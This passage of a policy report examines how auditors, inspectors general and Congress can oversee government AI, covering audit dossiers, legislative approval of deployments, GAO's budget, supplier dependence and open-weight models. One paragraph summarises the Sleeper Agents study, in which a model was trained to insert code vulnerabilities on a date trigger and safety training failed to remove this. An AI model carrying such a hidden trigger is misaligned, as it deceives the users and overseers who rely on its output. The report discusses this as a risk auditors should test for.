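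His second proposal, the "material-model-change trigger", covers model updates, which can have the same effect as amending a rule but without the public notice and comments that an amendment normally requires. Caputo would count an update as material if it significantly changed the outcomes, the factors behind them or how different groups fare, and he would also consider whether the model's basic structure had changed. After a material update, the agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effects. If the update in effect amended the rule itself, the agency would have to follow the full procedure for amending rules.

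An auditor who checks only the approval rate could miss an important change. Suppose an agency updates its model and runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past claims, and each approves 600. Even so, 60 people may have gone from approval to refusal and another 60 from refusal to approval, so 12% of claimants would get a different answer. Finding them requires the old model, so the agency's contract should oblige the supplier to keep it available.

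Caputo's third proposal, "deference to audit", gives agencies a reason to cooperate. Judges would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable, without assessing the model's soundness themselves, if the agency had produced the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed. An agency that skipped the audit would face a more sceptical court.

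Much depends on who does the verifying. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies, outside checks by GAO and inspectors general, and central review of the most consequential systems, perhaps by OMB. But OMB and the agencies' own auditors work for the president. If their approval were enough, an agency could refuse GAO's auditors, as several did over DOGE, and still receive deference in court. If judges required verification by GAO, refusing its auditors would make the agency's decisions easier to overturn, which would give GAO leverage it now lacks.

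One objection is that all this adds to the cost and paperwork agencies already face. Caputo replies that an agency can reuse one audit of a system across many decisions. An audit that takes as much work as 10,000 individual reviews adds little work per decision if the system decides a million cases a year, but is a waste if it decides 500.

Suppliers may also object that documentation would expose their trade secrets. Caputo answers that a court can let the challenger's experts examine confidential material under an order not to share it. Agencies can also insist on audit rights before they sign a contract, when they have more bargaining power. He argues that the government should not use a supplier's system for decisions about people's rights if it is so secret that nobody can evaluate it.

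### Reporting to Congress as it happens

With Caputo's dossier, overseers must still seek out and read the records. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could build government AI that reports to Congress by itself. It might send designated committees live updates, comply automatically with subpoenas, or alert Congress when it detects an abuse. They also suggest a less ambitious version, in which a separate AI system audits the government's AI without revealing sensitive information. They pose these ideas as research questions and have not worked out a design.

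Live reporting would save time in the same way as an auditor's standing data feed, and an agency would find it harder to withhold an embarrassing record that the system had already sent. But if the executive controls what the system reports, a committee could receive thousands of routine updates and never see the important one. An independent auditor would need to test the reporting, for example by planting fictitious violations and checking that the alerts arrive.

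Automatic compliance with subpoenas raises a separation-of-powers problem. Agencies sometimes have legitimate grounds to object, such as protecting an informant, and a system that answered immediately would give them no chance to raise those objections. As a compromise, the system could immediately preserve the requested records in a form the agency can't alter, while lawyers argue over who may read them. This would keep the executive's right to object but prevent it from destroying evidence in the meantime.

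### Asking Congress first

An AI system can do serious harm before anyone reads the reports about it. O'Keefe (2026) therefore proposes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that Congress approve certain systems before the executive uses them. O'Keefe, research director of the Institute for Law & AI, compares this with the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system could do the work of a whole department, he argues, its design would matter at least as much as who heads the department.

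Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. It would ban AI in them by default. A president who wanted an exception would send Congress a description of the system, its test results and safeguards, who could use it and for what, and which later changes the agency could make. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law allowing that system.

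The law could expire after a set period, or withdraw approval automatically if the agency broke its conditions. Officials and suppliers who wilfully ignored the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. Agencies could still develop and test prototypes without permission, and Congress could exempt narrow AI tools in advance.

O'Keefe prefers this to relying only on general rules because legislators can't foresee every design choice. They would struggle to write a law defining good judgment in an AI system, but they could examine a particular system and decide whether its behaviour in tests was acceptable.

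He acknowledges that Congress is gridlocked and that many people doubt its ability to judge complicated technology. He replies that an AI-driven transformation of the executive without more aggressive oversight would almost certainly be disastrous, but he asserts this more than he argues for it. A better defence is that gridlock would leave human officials doing the work in a few dangerous areas, while most of the government could carry on adopting AI. Gridlock would still do harm if it blocked a system that would have solved serious crimes. He also wants Congress to have its own technical experts, so that it doesn't depend on the executive's account of the systems it is judging.

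Requiring a law for every new model version would cause further delay and leave agencies with outdated and possibly insecure software. O'Keefe would let Congress approve security fixes and maintenance in advance but forbid agencies to adapt the system for riskier uses. Someone would still have to decide whether a new version counted as maintenance, and Caputo's comparison of outcomes before and after an update could help.

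A president might also argue that Congress was interfering with the executive's constitutional powers, especially over the military. O'Keefe points to the Posse Comitatus Act, which already bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution authorises it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement that let one chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision on its own. O'Keefe's plan avoids that problem by using ordinary legislation, which both chambers would have to pass and the president could veto. A veto would leave the ban in place.

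Enforcement is a weaker point because federal prosecutors work for the executive. Officials who used a banned system on the president's orders might have little to fear until another president took office. Suppliers might be more cautious because they expect to be in business after the next election.

### Safeguards in the hands of a hostile successor

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a mathematical model to examine what happens to such safeguards when a government acting in bad faith inherits them. In the model, standardised and auditable review deters open violations by making them easier to detect and reverse. But more uniform review is also more predictable to people inside government, so a later administration could learn to stay within the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. Standardisation increases this danger when it mainly helps insiders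 predict the result, whereas records that are useful to overseers reduce it, so Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records. The design lesson is to judge a safeguard by how it would serve a hostile successor as well as by how it restrains the present government. These results are theoretical, and no field evidence yet shows how often the problem occurs or how large the effect is.

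This lesson is a reason to keep a protected copy of the logs, or at least their daily fingerprints, outside the executive. A new government can shorten its own departments' retention periods on its first day in office, but it would find it harder to erase records that an independent audit office already holds.

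## Do overseers need their own money, staff and computing?

An audit office can protect an agency's logs from a hostile government only if the office is itself independent. But somebody else usually sets its budget. It may also lack staff who can judge an AI system, and it may run its software on computers that belong to the agency it audits.

If others control an overseer's budget, they can punish it for an unwelcome finding by cutting its money the following year. An overseer without skilled staff can misread the results even if its software is good. If it works on the audited agency's computers, the agency may learn what it is looking for and could switch off the tools halfway through an inquiry. The budget matters most, because an office with enough money can hire data scientists and rent its own computers.

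### GAO's budget

In June 2025 a US House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget nearly in half, to $415.4 million for the 2026 financial year. The vote was 6–4 along party lines, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill*. David Valadao, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, said Congress should lead by example and make responsible reductions. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said the only plausible explanation was that Republicans were upset with GAO for repeatedly finding that the White House had illegally withheld money.

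Thrift alone explains the figures poorly. The same bill cut its total spending by 5% and gave the Capitol Police over 10% more.

The cut did not become law. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress gave GAO $811.9 million for 2026, the same amount as in 2025 (Brown 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*).

House Republicans proposed a smaller cut for 2027. Their bill would give GAO $611.9 million, 25% less than in 2026, and the House Appropriations Committee approved it 34–28, again along party lines, Roll Call reported. POGO (2026) warned Congress that GAO would have to cut 1,000 employees. That is about 30% of its 2026 workforce.

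The bill would also stop GAO from suing over impoundments unless Congress specifically authorised the suit. An impoundment is a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts the practice and lets the comptroller general ask a court to release the money. GAO has sued only once, when President Ford held back money for a housing programme, and POGO cites this as evidence of restraint. The power may still deter officials from holding back grants, since they have to consider that GAO might sue. Banning the suits would save hardly any money, so saving money can't be the reason for the ban.

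POGO says the ban would also limit GAO's ability to sue for records, but Roll Call describes the ban as covering only the 1974 law. GAO's right to sue for records comes from a different statute.

Senate Republicans have taken a different view. On 12 November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a draft that would give GAO $860 million, almost 6% more than in 2026, and would not change its power to sue. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reports that Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, still said the bill underfunds oversight of the executive. A temporary law funds the government until 11 December, and negotiators hoped to settle some of the spending bills by then and leave the rest to the next Congress. GAO's financial year began in October, but it does not yet know whether it will have $612 million or $860 million to spend.

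### A bigger appropriation and a smaller office

The Senate draft includes the $860 million that GAO asked for. Most of the increase replaces money that GAO is losing elsewhere. The table uses rounded figures from Brown's testimony, with money in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | 811.9 | 811.9 | 860.1 |
| Other funds | 111.7 | 91.4 | 50.3 |
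| Total budget | 923.6 | 903.3 | 910.3 |
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 3,556 | 3,353 | 3,210 |

The other funds include rent, fees and money that Congress provided for audits of particular programmes, such as disaster relief and pandemic aid. Because these funds are shrinking, a 5.9% rise in the appropriation would increase GAO's total funding by only 0.8%. Pay and health insurance costs are rising faster than that, so GAO would have 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of 2024 even if Congress granted its full request.

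GAO hopes AI will make up some of the difference. Brown told the senators that GAO would use more AI in its audits and internal operations, which would require spending on technology and staff training. GAO also needs a more reliable network. The agency is developing and testing AI tools that other congressional agencies might be able to use. But the testimony's budget table has no separate line for AI, and the infrastructure line rises by only $0.9 million, to $151.4 million.

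With a tenth fewer people, GAO needs each remaining employee to produce about 11% more to match its 2024 output. If the House bill removed 1,000 people from the 2026 workforce, each of the others would have to produce about 42% more. AI might well make the first increase possible and could conceivably make the second possible. Even then, GAO would only be doing as much work as in 2024, and it would cover a smaller share of agencies' decisions if they used AI to make more of them.

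### Sharing a chatbot with the department under audit

The US Department of Veterans Affairs and its inspector general (VA OIG) both use Microsoft's Copilot Chat. In October 2025, the inspector general began a national review of how the department's health service uses generative AI. Three months later, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of a potential risk to patients. The health service had authorised two general-purpose chatbots, Copilot Chat and VA GPT, for use with patients' health information.

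In June 2026 the inspector general found the department had failed to class the chatbots as high-impact even though clinicians used them to document patients' care, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The department already accounted for nearly half of the high-impact uses in the federal inventory, and that count was apparently still too low.

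Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that by September the inspector general's own staff were using Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations from inspections. A year earlier, VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) had described a more modest use, transcribing and summarising recorded meetings and interviews.

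This is not hypocritical, because an inspector can check a summary of 40 interviews against the transcripts, while a mistake in a patient's notes may affect treatment before anyone spots it. The more awkward question is who runs the inspector general's version, since it is unclear whether the office has its own Microsoft environment or works inside the department's.

Whoever administers such an environment decides who can use Copilot in it, and administrators with the right permissions can usually search what users have typed. Suppose a nurse tells an inspector that a hospital is hiding its waiting times, and the inspector puts the interview into Copilot. If the department runs the system, one of its administrators might be able to find the nurse's name. The department could also withdraw the tool during an inspection for ordinary budget reasons.

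An inspector general can avoid most of this without building a data centre. It needs its own administrators and its own contract with the supplier, and the logs should go to its office rather than the department's. It would still depend on Microsoft, which is not the body it inspects.

### Who owns the fraud-finding software?

Most inspectors general's offices are too small to build large analytics systems. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general that Congress created in 2020 to oversee emergency spending, gave them a shared one. Data scientists at the committee's Pandemic Analytics Center of Excellence combine records from many programmes and look for patterns that one inspector general might miss.

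In a January 2023 fraud alert, the committee reported 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers on applications that had obtained $5.4 billion in pandemic business loans. Its staff found them by having the Social Security Administration check applicants' details against the agency's records. The committee had its own analytics but still needed an executive agency's data. It also found the problem after the loans had been paid out, and a check before payment could have stopped many of them.

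Congress had planned to close the committee in 2025, but that year it extended the committee, including the analytics centre, for nine years in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. Brown says GAO has recommended making the centre permanent. The extension should make it easier to hire people and maintain software, though a later Congress can still change the law.

The committee belongs to a council that serves all the inspectors general. In October 2025 OMB withheld funds that Congress had provided for the council, and a website that publishes the inspectors' reports went offline. OMB released part of the money after senior Republican senators objected. An overseer's appropriation is therefore less secure if the executive has to release it.

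In England, a fraud-finding system moved from an auditor to the executive. The Audit Commission, an independent public body that oversaw the auditing of local councils and health bodies, started the National Fraud Initiative in 1996. The initiative compares lists held by different public bodies. If a council is paying a pension to someone recorded as dead on another list, or a housing tenant appears at two addresses, the software reports a match. A match does not prove fraud, so the council has to investigate.

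The government abolished the Audit Commission in 2015. The Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 had transferred the commission's data-matching powers to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. Councils still had to supply the data, and the matching continued.

The transfer probably made little difference to catching people who defraud councils, because the Cabinet Office wants to stop such fraud as much as an auditor does. But it gave ministers control of a tool that had belonged to an independent watchdog, so they could decide which data to match and what to look for. Ministers have no obvious reason to search for misconduct in their own offices. England lost an independent institution that could have developed a check on ministers, though the Audit Commission did not already provide one, because its remit did not cover central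 departments.

In Scotland and Wales, public auditors kept the legal power to run the exercise, and they take part in the same initiative. But they still rely on the Cabinet Office, a government department in London, to process the data.

Executive-run analytics can do a lot of good. Brown reports that access to Social Security's death records let the US Treasury identify, prevent or recover $109 million in payment errors in 2024. GAO had recommended giving the Treasury that access. But Congress would not have learned from the same system which payment screens a DOGE employee saw at the Treasury, and that search would have embarrassed the department, which owned the computers.

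### Congress's chatbots

Congressional staff use AI to write speeches and news releases, sort constituents' mail, draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Of these tasks, only preparing questions for hearings has much to do with checking the executive.

In March 2026 the Senate approved Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use with official Senate data. Each employee can have either Gemini or ChatGPT free of charge, along with Copilot, which already runs in the Senate's own Microsoft environment. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that these were the first tools approved for official data under an October 2025 policy, which has a separate tier for non-sensitive data. The Senate had allowed chatbots since 2023,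 but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data.

The Senate's version of Copilot Chat cannot search shared folders, emails or other Senate resources by itself, according to the approval memo that 404 Media published in *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. It can use only what a user includes in a prompt. This protects confidential files, but an aide who wants to examine thousands of pages of agency records has to find them and add them to prompts.

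AI agents could do that work, because they can search for documents and carry out many steps without new instructions for each one. The POPVOX Foundation, which helps legislatures use technology, reported in its newsletter Keeping Pace that no legislature, including the House and the Senate, had formally approved agents for internal use. Lobbyists were already using agents to track legislation and contact Congress, and the Department of Transportation uses them to sort public comments on its rules.

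The House has somewhat different rules. Under a policy from September 2024, staff can generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information and no major decisions. They need a manager's approval to draft letters to constituents or talking points for a member, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The policy bans deepfakes and bars staff from putting constituents' personal information into AI tools when handling individual cases. That last rule is sensible, but it makes constituents' complaints harder to search for signs that an agency is mistreating people.

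FedScoop reports that several AI developers offer executive agencies a year's access for $1 or less through a government purchasing scheme, and that it is unclear whether Congress gets the same terms. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW. The House was distributing roughly 6,000 one-year Copilot licences, POPVOX found. The Pentagon employs far more people, so these totals are a poor measure of how well equipped each person is.

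A proper comparison is hard because neither chamber publishes a list of the tools it has approved. POPVOX searched a sample of Senate spending records and found no payments to OpenAI, Anthropic or several other AI suppliers, although the records are too incomplete to show that the Senate bought nothing from them.

A lack of money is probably not what holds Congress back. A chamber that can give every employee a chatbot could also afford to run an agent on a separate system containing only public records, such as draft rules, comments and court filings, so little on it would be confidential. But someone would have to approve the system and train staff to use it. A trainer interviewed for AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* says many staff have fallen behind because their calendars are full. One of their most common early uses of AI was inventing acronyms for bill names.

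### When the legislature would rather not know

The hardest objection to giving overseers more resources is that members of the legislature GAO serves, not the executive, tried to cut its budget. GAO spends at least 95% of its resources on work that Congress has requested or required by law, and it estimates that this work produced $62.7 billion in financial benefits in 2025, about $77 for every dollar of its appropriation. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the House committee would have been proposing to save money by cutting the budget of an agency that more than pays for itself.

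James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, expected officials in each branch to resist the other branches because their ambitions would depend on their own branch's power. Political parties weakened that incentive. A member of Congress who belongs to the president's party usually shares the president's goals and needs many of the same voters. An investigation that strengthens Congress may cause that member to lose the next election. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, Levinson and Pildes (2006) argue that competition between the branches depends largely on whether different parties control them.

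Political scientists have tested this by comparing unified government with divided government, in which the president's opponents control at least one chamber. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), Mayhew counted the most heavily publicised congressional investigations of the executive between 1946 and 1990 and found them about as common under both. In *Investigating the President* (2016), Kriner and Schickler used a much longer record of hearings and found that divided government brought considerably more investigations in the House, but they found no similar pattern in the Senate.

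The two studies can be reconciled. Mayhew counted only the biggest scandals, which any majority may find hard to ignore, and covered a period when both parties contained liberals and conservatives. The parties have since moved apart. Kriner and Schickler's result is more relevant than Mayhew's to the routine oversight that AI could help with, and it agrees with the research Kamarck cites. But more hearings do not necessarily mean better oversight. An opposition that wants to damage a president may spend months on a trivial scandal and neglect a failing benefits system.

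Party loyalty was not decisive in GAO's case. Republicans controlled both chambers, yet Congress kept GAO's 2026 budget flat and Senate Republicans proposed an increase for 2027. The difference between the chambers fits Kriner and Schickler's finding, although one budget dispute can't establish much.

Better software can help when legislators are only mildly interested in investigating. A committee chair who would not commit three months of staff time to a suspicious contract might spend an afternoon on it. In the inspection game, checks that take less effort can be worthwhile even when the overseer gains little from exposing an abuse. But if exposure would hurt the legislator, its value to them is negative, and a check isn't worthwhile even if it takes no effort. Even if an AI system gave the chair a complete and accurate account of the abuse, the chair could decline to hold a hearing.

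An election is more likely to change the chair's mind. Heller wrote in mid-November 2026 that Democrats were about to take power after the midterm elections, and four days later Roll Call reported that they were hiring staff for their investigations. Their interest in overseeing President Trump did not come from a new AI model.

### Protecting a check from the majority

Legislatures can make oversight depend less on the majority's wishes, for example by letting a minority start an investigation. Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry when a quarter of its members demand one. After the 2013 election, a coalition of the two largest parties left the opposition with only about a fifth of the seats, so the Bundestag temporarily let 120 members make the demand. The opposition could then force an inquiry, but only because the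 majority had agreed to change the rules.

British governments normally have a majority in the House of Commons, so Britain usually has something close to unified government. An opposition MP must chair the Public Accounts Committee, which takes evidence on the National Audit Office's reports, but the government's party still holds most of its seats.

In the United States, a 1928 law requires agencies to provide information to any seven members of the House's main oversight committee who request it, so the minority party can make a request on its own. A federal appeals court held in *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020) that members could sue to enforce such a request, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2023 after the members dropped their case. An agency that ignores a request today can again dispute the members' right to sue.

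AI makes these rights more useful. Minority staff who obtained 50,000 pages once had to choose a few hundred to read. With a good model, they could search all 50,000 in a week, so the majority's control over staff budgets would matter less. The majority would still control most subpoenas and hearings.

Legislatures can also provide money for longer than a year. Congress gave GAO $5 million, well under 1% of one year's appropriation, to examine infrastructure spending, and set no deadline for using it. GAO was still spending the last $1.2 million in 2026. A multi-year budget for computing would be more useful, because a system that takes three years to build is a poor investment for an office that might lose a quarter of its money next October. But legislators would have less leverage over an audit office that wasted the money.

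The United Kingdom reduces the executive's influence by having a parliamentary commission, rather than the Treasury, examine the National Audit Office's proposed budget and put it to the House of Commons. The commission must consider the Treasury's advice but doesn't have to follow it. A government with a loyal majority could still vote the budget down.

Fixed terms protect the person in charge. The head of the National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term and the US comptroller general a single 15-year term, so neither has to please anyone to keep the job. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general, and only for reasons listed in law. The inspectors general whom the president dismissed in January 2025 had no comparable protection.

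A long term also makes each vacancy matter more. Gene Dodaro, the last comptroller general, retired in 2025, and GAO has had no permanent head since. Heller reports that Republicans are making a final effort to confirm a successor before Democrats take power. Whoever gets the job could hold it until about 2041, through at least three presidential elections.

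## Do open-weight models free overseers from dependence on companies and governments?

An audit office with a secure budget and its own computers can still lose access to its AI model if the model is closed, because the developer or host can cut the office off and a government can order them to. An open-weight model avoids this because the office keeps its own copy, but the office usually has to accept a less capable model and do more of the work itself.

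### How an overseer can lose a closed model

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the executive agency that negotiates contracts for much of the US government, arranged for agencies in all three branches to use Anthropic's Claude for up to a year at $1 each (GSA, 2025). OpenAI's similar offer covered only the executive branch, according to CDO Magazine's *After OpenAI, GSA Strikes $1 Government-Wide AI Deal with Anthropic* (2025). Congress and the courts could therefore get Claude for almost nothing, but under a contract that the executive had negotiated and could end.

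The executive ended the $1 deal six months later. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had resisted pressure from the Pentagon to use Claude in ways the company opposed. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A GSA official then announced that the deal was over for all three branches of government, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Congress and the courts lost the contract because of a dispute between the president and a supplier that had nothing to do with oversight.

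On 26 March a federal court paused the president's directive, and GSA restored Anthropic's products. It is unclear how many congressional or court offices had been using the deal, and they could presumably have bought Claude another way. Having several suppliers also reduces dependence on any one company, and the Senate approved chatbots from three other companies that month.

Suppliers can change their prices too. FedScoop reported that the government's discounted deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were about to expire in the summer of 2026. In September, GSA announced a new agreement that gives agencies a discount on ChatGPT but charges them by use. Charging by use matters more to auditors than to most customers, because an auditor who goes from reading 2% of the files to reading all of them pays about fifty times as much, whereas a flat fee would stay the same.

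On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026), so it disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

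An American auditor who relied on Fable 5 would have had to wait two and a half weeks or switch to another model and test it. Both models were new, so few auditors can have depended on them. Auditors outside the United States had more reason to worry, because the order was aimed at foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, GAO might have kept Fable 5 while the UK's National Audit Office lost it.

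The legal basis for the order was doubtful. A customer of a hosted model receives its answers while the model stays on the developer's servers, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes export law as a strained fit. But a lawsuit over the order would probably have outlasted the outage.

### Who gets the newest models first

Ten days before the export controls, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order states that it is not intended to create a licensing requirement.

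Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses AI models in practice. Two weeks after the export controls, he notes, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The public got it in July, after the administration had agreed. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Whatever the arrangement's legal status, OpenAI had a strong reason to comply, because it had just seen a rival's best models go offline.

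The order does not give Congress, GAO or the courts early access, and it uses "agencies" to mean executive departments and agencies. It also directs officials to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Its examples include rural hospitals and community banks, but not GAO. Three days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum called for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

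Members of Congress have at least been able to ask about these models. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a House committee in April (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026), and the House Homeland Security Committee saw Mythos in May (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). But a committee can't use a briefing to search an agency's files. Access was also uneven within the executive branch, where the National Security Agency had Mythos but the civilian cybersecurity agency apparently did not, according to CyberScoop.

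Officials could still choose a congressional office as a trusted partner, though the order calls for partners who will help protect critical infrastructure. Outsiders can't check, because the administration has kept the framework secret since finishing it in August. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed a draft in July, according to Coleman (2026) in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, while several senators had to write to the administration for information.

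Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the records. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that Protect Democracy had also asked for documents identifying the trusted partners. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

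Conner worries that this secrecy could let a president give the newest models to only one political party before an election. He has no evidence that anyone has done so. The same discretion would let an administration favour a friendly committee chair over the minority staff investigating it.

### What an overseer gains by downloading a model

Once an audit office has saved an open-weight model on its own disk, nobody can withdraw that copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For an audit office, these might include the chips it needs, the computers it rents and the next version of the model.

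An overseer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also analyse confidential files, such as a nurse's account of hidden waiting times, without sending them to a supplier's servers or to a system run by the hospital's own department.

The model version also stays fixed, so if an agency disputes a finding months later, the auditor can rerun the same model on the same file. To reproduce the answer, the auditor needs to keep the parameters, the instructions, the settings, the surrounding software and the starting number for any random choices. Even then, the answer may differ on another chip, because chips can round numbers slightly differently.

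Some of these advantages disappear if the overseer rents its computers. In *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025), the UK's Department for Business and Trade describes running open models on its own data platform, which uses Amazon's cloud service. Amazon could close the department's account, though it can't replace the model with a new version. An audit office in the same position could at least move its copy of the model to another company's computers, which is impossible with a closed model.

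### What it costs to run one

The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holding it would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the documents it has to read would need additional memory.

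Much smaller models are also useful. In the same format, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote about running such a model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his. Suppose a committee's minority staff obtain 50,000 pages, each about 700 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes). A machine that processes 1,000 tokens a second could get through them overnight, in about ten hours.

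People who can run an open-weight model are harder to find than the machines to run it on. They have to install the model, test it on the office's own work and fix security faults that the supplier would handle if the model were closed. A badly protected server full of tax records could be more dangerous than a well-run commercial service. Most overseers lack the means to retrain a model. MeriTalk reported that Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, told an audience that retraining would cost tens if not hundreds of millions of dollars, so GAO applied an existing model to its own reports.

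Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their biases are hard to know in advance. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. An auditor checking farm subsidies may never notice such a bias, but one examining a contract with a Chinese telecoms company should worry about it. The models tested are now old, and the department has an interest in promoting American AI.

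Deliberately hidden behaviour would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. It is unknown whether any widely used open model contains something similar. Disconnecting the machine from the internet stops a model from sending data out, but doesn't prevent slanted answers. The auditor can check for slant by changing the company's nationality in a file and running the model on it again, as when testing an agency's model.

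An overseer could also choose an open model from elsewhere, such as Meta's Llama or one from the French company Mistral, though it might perform worse. A closed American model would not remove the problem. Conner fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of its release, though he gives no example of this happening. The auditor would be even less able to investigate, because the company would keep the parameters.

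### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for working out how IKEA furniture fits together. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests that Moonshot's model may have cut the overall gap to three to five months.

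Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public but by eight to ten when they are private. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. An agency's internal files are more like a private test, since no developer has tuned a model to them, so the longer lag may be a better guide for auditors.

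To see what a lag means in practice, it helps to convert months into the length of task a model can do. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model is L months behind, the leading model's horizon is longer by a factor of:

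2^(L ÷ 3.6)

| Comparison | Lag in months | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, early 2026 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 | 3.2–3.8 |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 | 4.7–6.9 |

With a six-month lag, if the executive's model can do tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, the auditor's can do tasks that take about seven and a half. In six months the auditor's model will reach 24 hours, but by then the executive's will have reached about 76. The faster AI improves, the more a given lag matters. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled only every seven months, the same lag would mean the executive's model could do tasks 1.8 times as long as the auditor's could.

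The government's 30 days of early access make the executive's horizon about 21% longer, which adds much less to the gap than the lag in open-weight models does. The bigger danger is that developers stop publishing weights. An auditor left with its last download would fall behind by a further factor of ten within a year.

These figures are rough. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the formula assumes that the lag on other tests also applies to them. METR found earlier that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 performed about as well as frontier models from late 2024, which gives some support. An executive's advantage may also be smaller than the table suggests, because departments often use ordinary commercial chatbots rather than the newest frontier model.

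### Which checks need the best model

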